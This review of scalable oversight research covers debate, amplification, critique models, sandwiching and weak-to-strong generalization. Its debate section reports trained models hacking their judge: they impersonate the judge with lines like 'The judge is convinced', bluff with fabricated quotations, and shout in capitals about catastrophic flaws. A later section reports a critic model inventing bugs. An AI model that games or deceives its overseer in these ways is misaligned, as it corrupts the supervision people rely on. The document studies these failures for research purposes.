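
### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most substantial test in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the judge at first, but soon solved more. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model for being right.

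Debate's PGR of about 45% compares the model's peak accuracy on new problems after debate training (74.74%), after training with no opponent (72.63%) and after training on correct answers (77.30%):

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The ceiling comes from a single run, while the debate figure pools four runs and the baseline pools three. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

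They care more about what happened after the peak. With no opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, but with debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Developers who lacked the correct answers would not know when to stop training, so this stability could matter much more to them than two percentage points.

The model with no opponent learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. With a weaker judge, one such comment was "The judge is convinced". The standard judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

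Tricks like this work on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique may help with only a few. This may explain why training for the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than training for correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model could learn to fool the judge everywhere from even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the hacking faster, and making Alice write her solution in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy.

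### What the critic learned

Debate protected Alice's answers but did not make Bob honest. Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions in most runs and to make the strongest case against Alice in one, but after training he behaved the same way under both. Early on he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did. Some of his criticisms were about steps Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. He also used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

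Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, right and wrong solutions earn her the same reward, so she has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but left his hidden reasoning unrestricted. They believe that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. However, the limits may stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

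To test a weaker judge, the team turned off its step-by-step reasoning and allowed it fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing, making up quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the standard judge. Like Bob, however, she used capital letters and accused her opponent of misconduct, so her replies were not good examples of honest argument either.

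In another experiment, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training, she sometimes revealed this by writing that she "was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as usual. This fits the idea that a right answer is easier to defend, but Alice also learned to ignore the instruction when she had no opponent. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and have not yet tried it on a model that learned to deceive in earlier training.

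They also trained a critic using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, so a critic may be able to tell whether a solution is right and still have trouble convincing the judge. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

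Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters might forget how to refute lies and swing between honesty and lying. The DeepMind team looked for cycles by having versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training play each other, and found none. Both improved at first and had mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. But this test measured who won, so it can't show whether Bob's honesty rose and fell.

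It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. Arcadia Alignment, using best-of-N, found that a fixed critic worked about as well as an optimised one. The results may differ because a proposer in training has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, which can't happen in best-of-N. But Arcadia Alignment used few problems, and Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their runs.

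### How much persuasion cost

Sceptics of debate were right that a debater would learn to exploit the judge if that was the easiest way to win. Critic models did so in both 2026 training experiments, and one learned to bluff even with a word limit. In 2018 one of debate's inventors guessed that short statements would help against manipulation but not solve the problem, which is roughly what happened at DeepMind.

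But the proposed answers still improved. In the Qwen experiment, they improved even while the critic was misleading the judge, which the argument against debate gave little reason to expect. A dishonest opponent can still make wrong answers less rewarding than right ones. As in the 2026 pixel experiments, debate's main benefit was limiting how far a model could hack the judge.

Supporters of debate predicted that better debaters would make a fixed judge more accurate, but results have been mixed. Arnesen and colleagues found a small gain in debates about a text hidden from the judge. In DeepMind's experiment the judge's accuracy mostly held steady, and in the Qwen experiment it fell. Debate can therefore improve a model without giving its supervisor a reliable way to tell whether a particular answer is right. This matters if someone wants to use debates to check a deployed model as well as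 to train it.

Mathematics made these effects easy to measure, but maths problems don't test much of what the critics feared. Kenton and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. A judge that finds a flaw may therefore still have to solve the problem on its own to find out whether the answer is right. DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. Nobody could check a research plan this way if its results will take years to arrive. A flattering or one-sided argument may also be harder to tell from a sound one when no calculation can settle the question.

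The answer key also helped the researchers get debate to work, because they could see that Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit, and could then change the rules. On a task without known answers, developers would still notice a critic that won almost every debate, but they could miss a slower decline in accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models on such tasks and using a more powerful model's verdicts as a substitute for the truth. That would help with tasks the more powerful model can judge well, but developers training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to supply the verdicts.

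## Amplification, task decomposition and model-written critiques

Researchers have tested amplification much less than debate, and mostly one part at a time. One experiment ran the whole training loop, but on puzzles that a program could split into parts. Others had people or models split up more realistic work, without the training loop. The most practical results came from a related idea, training models to point out flaws in answers so that people can judge them better.

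### Five toy problems

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues trained a small network, X, on five kinds of puzzle. In one kind, X gets a table that maps each of 64 numbers to another number, and has to output the number reached by starting at, say, 5 and applying the table 40 times.

H, the supervisor in this experiment, was a program that split each problem in half. To find where 40 steps from 5 lead, H first queried X for where 20 steps from 5 lead. If X returned 17, H queried X for where 20 steps from 17 lead and gave the result as the final answer. H could also look up single steps in the table. At first, H could solve only problems of two or three steps, using the lookups alone. Once X had learned to copy those answers, H and X together could solve problems of up to seven steps, then 15, 31 and 63.

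X learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training took only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H for each kind of puzzle, because another network learned to imitate H.

This tested the training loop because X was learning from a team made up mostly of copies of X, with no outside score to correct it. Its mistakes could have compounded, but accuracy fell only slightly from each level of difficulty to the next.

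The experiment involved no human judgement, though. Each question had one right answer and an exact way of splitting it, which made the experiment easy to run and score. Christiano and colleagues also chose the training questions to cover every subquestion H might ask. Training a model on transit planning in the same way would require also training it on construction costs, interest rates and any other topic the subquestions raised.

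### People who see only part of a problem

The research organisation Ought (2018) studied whether people could answer hard questions by dividing the thinking among individuals who don't know the big picture, an approach it called factored cognition. By the end of 2018 it was building one web app in which people split questions into subquestions and another, Relay, in which they could divide the work however they liked. Some puzzles had obvious parts to separate out. *Solving math problems by relay*, a discussion of Relay, mentions a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

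Ought then turned from splitting up tasks to splitting up the job of checking an expert's work. In January 2020, it published an experiment that used 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert (Ought, 2020). An expert read each review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims.

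The judges never saw the review, and each judgement covered only one step of the argument. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another might see all the subclaims and decide whether they made the main claim likely. If the judges thought any step was weak, the whole argument failed.

Participants who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of the 51, so they had no useful prior knowledge. With the longest arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, whereas rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

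Many of the mistakes came from missing context. For one false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, the quotations offered as support called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but a short quotation could not easily show this. True claims could fail for a similar reason. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film avant-garde without using the word, so no single sentence would prove that the film was avant-garde.

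Ought suggested making the arguments longer and letting the second expert explain objections in words. It hoped to eventually use five-level arguments to check claims about whole collections of books. The two-level arguments had about three subclaims each and needed about 30 human judgements per claim. At the same rate, a five-level argument would have around 150 steps and need more than 1,000 judgements.

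Ought later replaced its human participants with language models, probably in part because of the cost and the disagreement between judges. Its guide *Factored Cognition* describes "recipes", programs that break a task into small steps, as a way to supervise how a system reasons and not just its final results. The human experiments don't refute amplification, which assumes far larger teams than Ought could hire.

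Models also make mistakes when they work in steps. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. Working step by step, the model got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer at once, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the problems into steps made the model much more accurate, but one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

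### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) tried a form of amplification on novels. It used GPT-3, which could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into passages for the model to summarise. The model then summarised batches of those summaries, repeating the process until there was one summary of the whole book. The researchers trained the model on summaries written by people and on people's comparisons of the model's own summaries.

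People judging a summary had to read only the text it covered, either a passage or a batch of earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human summaries also got a 5 or 6, but human summaries were rated much higher on average.

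Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single stage, because errors built up as the model joined the parts. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he proposed marriage. A person judging the next stage would see only the wrong summary and could give a top rating to a summary that repeated the error.

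Joining the parts could also give details the wrong weight. When a version of the model trained only to imitate human summaries summarised Barack Obama's memoir, its best-rated attempt introduced a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, didn't say who she was, and moved on to Middle East policy. Wu and colleagues say that many summaries read like lists of events.

The model received its earlier summaries as context, but those summaries could omit details that mattered later. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through hints too small for any chapter summary to include. A person dividing the task could ask about such hints in every chapter, but only after suspecting that they mattered. Nobody could do so in this experiment, because a fixed program divided the task.

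Training on the higher stages was also disappointing. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all stages, and the final version of the all-stage model was noticeably worse than the version before it. Wu and colleagues suggest that each round of training changed the summaries that later stages received, so the model kept receiving inputs unlike those it had been trained on.

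They also left out distillation, which would have meant training a model to go straight from a book to its summary, because that required a model that could read the whole book. Current models can read a novel at once, which removes this obstacle but also much of the reason to split up novels.

### Critiques of summaries

Recursive reward modelling is closely related to amplification. It grew out of a DeepMind research agenda set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). RLHF is one form of reward modelling. In the recursive version, people judge hard tasks with help from assistants trained in the same way on easier ones. For example, a critic could help people judge answers, and another model could help people judge the critic.

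Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built the first of these assistants at OpenAI. They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

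People who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They found some fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and people might have been accepting bad critiques, so the researchers had writers plant a subtle flaw in some summaries. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of all criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

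Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model states the flaws it can recognise. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways:

1. They picked the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw.
2. They had the model criticise both summaries, and a person judged how serious each valid criticism was. They picked the summary with the less serious flaw.

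Choosing summaries by the model's ratings gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, which suggests that the model noticed problems it did not put into words. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between the two methods didn't shrink. The gap varied by task, and critiques did better than ratings on addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

Part of the gap may be harmless. The model might have learned which human writers tended to make mistakes and given lower ratings to summaries in their style, without detecting any particular flaw. But if a model can identify a bad answer and can't explain why it is bad, critiques give the supervisor no way to use what the model has learned. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in debate, where experts were often confident of answers they could not defend step by step.

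People could also judge the summaries fairly easily, in ten minutes at most. The experiment therefore tested whether critiques help people avoid oversights, but not whether critiques help them judge work beyond their ability.

### Invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to critique programs from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. It is hard to tell whether a critique of an ordinary program has missed a bug, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

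One program was supposed to open files only in a directory called "/safedir", which it enforced by checking whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. A reviewer could easily miss this error but could confirm it quickly once it was pointed out.

The contractors who reviewed code without help had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT, or even ordinary ChatGPT. They made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the libraries involved. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely outperform the models.

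CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Versions that found more real bugs also tended to invent more. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review mainly filtered it, often deleting comments but less often adding any. Their reviews had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's and were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's.

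CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided it deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critique may have swayed the second person.

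McAleese and colleagues assume that models trained on the improved reviews write better code, but they did not test this. They warn that critics could add consistent errors to the training data. Debate training at DeepMind later produced a critic that learned to bluff. CriticGPT's training had some protection against bluffing, because the contractors knew about the bugs they had planted. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they don't know when to add another step. Saunders and colleagues had also left critics of critics for future work.

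### Recursive methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems often split tasks recursively, but many do so without a person, whereas in amplification a person's way of splitting the question defines what a good answer is. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to hand parts of a task to copies of itself. Most of its subtasks were smaller versions of the original task, much like the halving in 2018. According to the paper, many real tasks need subtasks of different kinds, such as finding information, debugging and checking.

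*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) uses one model to split a task, solve the parts and write the standards for grading them. Rewarding the model for solving subtasks doesn't measure whether they were the right ones. The researchers don't use task success to train the grading standards, because the same model solves and grades, so the two roles could drift together and scores could rise without the work improving.

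*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) turns a large request into a tree of small choices, and a non-expert directs the work by selecting or ranking options at each point. This helps people say what they want, whereas amplification is also meant to help them find out what is true. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is for tasks that don't split easily. It divides the supervision among experts, who each rule out answers within their own field. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

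*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested task decomposition on 3,957 questions from areas such as fact-checking, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Gemini broke each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to supply the rest. This largely reversed the roles that people and models have in amplification.

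Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. With this help, their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, which is where an overseer is most useful. The share of all questions that people got right and Gemini got wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8%.

On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. The study did not show that the help caused the differences between conditions, and on some tasks the comparison model could search the web but the model giving help could not. Still, the results give a reason not to judge assistance by average accuracy alone. The contractors could see CriticGPT's false alarms, but people may not notice a plausible wrong answer to a subtask.

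### Which questions split well

Amplification relies on splitting hard questions into parts that someone can answer without seeing the whole. This works well when a part means the same thing in isolation. For example, following twenty steps through a table gives the same result whatever the larger question is, and a test for prime numbers works in any program that needs one. Splitting works less well when the rest of the text changes what a part means, as with the "kids" in the film review, or when nobody can tell which details matter until they have seen the others.

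These failures are stronger evidence against simple ways of splitting questions than against amplification itself. The original proposal lets the person ask follow-up questions and pass on context, which Ought's judges and the program that cut up novels could not do. But people can't ask for missing context unless they realise it is missing. Even a good split can fail if the answers to the parts are unreliable, the limit amplification shares with debates over obfuscated arguments.

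Critiques depend less on this premise, which may be why they came closer to practical use. The reviewer can see the whole program, and the critic only has to point to something the reviewer can check. This approach does not cover flaws that spread across a large program, which McAleese and colleagues did not study, or flaws that a model can recognise but not explain.

None of these studies, and possibly no published work, ran several rounds of amplification and distillation on open-ended tasks. Christiano and colleagues ran the loop only on puzzles with exact answers. Wu and colleagues came closest on a realistic task. They used repeated rounds of human feedback, with newer models preparing the material for later stages, but they split books in a fixed way and did no distillation. Yudkowsky's 2018 challenge was to produce a design in which all the parts work at once, whereas these experiments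 tested the parts separately.

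## Sandwiching as a measure of progress

Researchers have tested debate, amplification and critiques against baselines that differ from study to study. Cotra's 2021 sandwiching proposal offered all these methods a common target, supervision as good as an expert's.

### The full design

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggests a project in which software engineers first train a coding model on short puzzles, using demonstrations and feedback. People who can't code then try to train the model to the same standard.

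In the comments, Cotra agreed with a reader that neither the experts nor their data should play any part in the non-experts' training. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a good result came from the oversight method or from the experts.

One commenter compared the problem to a business owner who knows no law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also a legal expert still usually gets a much better contract. Cotra conceded that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but thought that trying it could produce them.

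*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and experts then check whether the non-experts are right. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because experts won't be able to provide this check for models that surpass them.

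### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues then ran a much simpler experiment. Their participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, the collection of story questions that Parrish and Michael also used. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

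The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. It made many mistakes, but unlike the dishonest debaters and consultants in other experiments, it had not been told to mislead anyone.

These were the percentages of correct answers:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
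| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants learned to trust the model on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, some asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so earlier answers would not influence later ones. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

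Each row for people is based on four participants and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each test but left out one from each who scored too high without the model's help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Those two were not really non-experts, but leaving them out made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer could not do.

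The assisted participants were often wrong when they felt sure. Their combined votes reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

### Working out a score

Suppose a coding model solves 80% of new puzzles when experts train it, 50% when non-experts train it with ordinary feedback, and 68% when non-experts train it with some oversight method. The method has closed 18 of the 30 points between ordinary feedback and expert supervision, a score of 0.6. The score uses the same formula as performance gap recovered, with a different floor and ceiling.

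The score could still mislead if researchers don't test the model before any of this training. If the model already solved 66% of the puzzles when simply asked, then the non-experts' ordinary feedback made it worse, and the oversight method improved it by only two points. Researchers also need to test the non-experts on the puzzles to confirm that they do worse than the model.

The MMLU results give a score of 0.40 if the floor is the model alone, and 0.55 if it is people alone:

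(75.4 − 65.6) / (90.0 − 65.6) = 0.40

(75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 0.55

For QuALITY the scores are 0.37 and 0.63. So the method looks slightly better on MMLU than on QuALITY with one floor, and worse with the other. The ceiling is uncertain too, because the 90% for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would do. If the committee would get 85%, the score of 0.40 becomes 0.51. Both ceilings also measure people answering questions, whereas Cotra's design calls for a model trained under expert supervision.

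### Oversight or shared knowledge

A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person does not oversee the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives about 48 correct answers. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model's answers to the other 70 without assessing them, the team gets 72 right. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores only 1.5 points more than the model alone.

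Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this explains part of the MMLU result. They reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right if their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. A replication found the same pattern. People may simply have talked longer about harder questions, but the finding doesn't support the idea that cross-examining the model was what helped.

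Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people for a new study, using questions that should be hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. Research guidance from GPT-4 gave no overall advantage either.

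These results suggest that every sandwiching study should include a baseline in which the person always accepts the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, which is the situation sandwiching deliberately creates. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

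### Substitutes for the experts and the non-experts

Replacing experts with an answer key makes experiments much cheaper, but it limits them to questions that have a key, and the key may be wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal list seven test sets they tried and abandoned. Three had too many wrong labels. On the other four, including the first version of the ARC puzzles, the models already scored nearly as high as the labels allowed.

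A task can also be too hard for sandwiching. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said his group wanted to move on from QuALITY partly because its stories are online, so judges can't have internet access. Rein and others therefore built GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists in the right field can answer but specialists in other sciences do poorly on, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. But in December 2023 GPT-4 with web search got only 39%, so the models of the time were too weak to debate the questions. A test set is useful for sandwiching only while models are good enough to help but not yet as good as the experts.

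Cotra had considered what to do once a model surpasses the experts. Researchers could give both experts and non-experts AI help and see whether the non-experts' supervision matched the experts'. They could also use hindsight, for example by comparing a stock-picking model trained on analysts' feedback with one trained on how prices changed over the following year.

For some tasks no expert exists even now. A model's accuracy can still be estimated using specialists who can only rule out answers, as in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, it has a one in three chance of being ruled out. So if specialists rule out the model's answer 10% of the time, the model is wrong about 30% of the time.

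Other researchers have replaced the non-experts with a weaker model. In the discussion of *Artificial sandwiching*, a post about this idea, one reader suggested testing whether a weak chess program could improve with advice from a strong one that sometimes recommends subtly losing moves. Bowman was unsure whether learning from unreliable advice was a problem specific to alignment. He mainly wanted model-only experiments as a quick way to test techniques before adapting them for people.

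Another reader thought that such experiments would leave out the most interesting part of sandwiching, which is conveying a person's wishes to a more capable system. A debate over two fixed answers does leave this out, but *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* includes it. In that paper, a non-expert tries to get a model to write a software specification, and success is measured by how close the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

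With so many substitutions, "sandwiching" now covers very different experiments. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts both weak-to-strong generalization and the use of model-written tests in place of human-written ones as methods tested by sandwiching.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) made the most direct attempt at a common measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (also titled *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*). They object to both usual baselines. A judge alone has less information than a judge who hears a debate, so debate is almost guaranteed to show some improvement. Comparing debate with consultancy mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

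Their agent score difference (ASD) measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

The experimenters run the method twice on the same question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other it argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge then gives the false answer. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from different runs. For example, if p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29.

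The measure needs no assumption about how often an adviser lies, so researchers can apply it to debate, consultancy, RLHF or a judge working alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the debaters and consultants. To avoid infinite values they used squared errors in place of logarithms, which makes the highest possible score 2:

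| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions (a simple stand-in for RLHF) | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate's lead over consultancy was about seven times its lead over the judge alone, so reporting only the comparison with consultancy would have made debate look far more useful than reporting only the comparison with the judge alone.

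The experiment was small, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues present it as a demonstration. The measure relies on models lying competently when told to. An average can also hide rare failures, and a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer could do great harm, so Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) is another attempt to measure how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. Neither approach has become standard. Recchia and colleagues cite the criticism of consultancy, but no later study seems to have reported an ASD. In 2026, Carro and colleagues used accuracy, researchers at Google DeepMind used accuracy and performance gap recovered, and Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1.

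The apparent size of a result can depend heavily on the measure used. For the larger Qwen models on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1 but by only 2.5 points of accuracy. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject about equally often. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 and a judge who approves 90% at random gets 0.40, although both are right half the time.

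Elasky and colleagues checked the larger Qwen models on code and found that this effect could explain about one point of debate's 14-point lead. They also recalculated their results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions a judge approves minus the share of incorrect ones it approves. A judge that guesses gets zero, however often it approves. Debate still did significantly better in five of the eight comparisons. Youden's J is similar to the ASD, since both measure how much better correct answers fare with the judge than incorrect ones, but the incorrect solutions here were mistakes, not deliberate lies.

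### Practice or scoreboard

Cotra might not see the lack of a common score as a failure. She wrote that she was "just trying to get the ball rolling" by proposing a formula for designing research projects, and told a commenter that the point was to practise what researchers will eventually need to do. *Automation collapse* likewise treats sandwiching as one test among several within a research programme. In this test, people with extra context check some data, and researchers see whether feedback from people without that context leads a model to the same results. A team can use the test to choose between two versions of its own method, even if other teams can't compare their scores with it.

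This is a good defence of Cotra's proposal. Bowman and colleagues' experiment was useful in the same way, because it showed that sandwiching was practical with existing models and produced data that Recchia and colleagues could later reanalyse. But the defence fits their research programme less well. The aim stated in their paper's title is to measure progress, and the outer loop is supposed to end with researchers judging whether any version of a method is good enough for the task, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. Few researchers, if any, have trained one model under non-experts and another under experts, compared the two, and repeated this until they could make that judgement.

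## Weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers train the same strong model twice, once with a weak supervisor's labels and once with correct labels, and measure the difference in performance. Sandwiching studies have rarely made this comparison. The supervisor is a small model instead of a person, so the experiment is easy to repeat.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained only to continue text. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. In each experiment, they trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data. They then trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels for the other half. The strong ceiling was the performance of another copy of the large model trained on correct labels.

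They did this for three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. In the second, the model had to find the best move in chess puzzles. In the third, reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covered:

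| Task | Plain training | With the confidence loss | With another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | About 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and largest student, often above 0.5 with better supervisors | Nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Slightly higher with bootstrapping |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | No figure given | Higher with bootstrapping |
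| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | No figure given | 0.1 to 0.2 higher with extra training on the replies |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model before any training on the puzzles, when its only exposure to chess was from games in its pretraining data. PGR doesn't show this harm because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before that training.

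Bootstrapping replaces one large gap in size between the supervising model and the model it trains with several small gaps. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest model. Bootstrapping made no difference to reward models, but it helped with chess, where small gaps gave good results and large ones did not.

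### How the confidence loss works

Plain training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, even if the student is right. The confidence loss lets the student partly keep its own opinion. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

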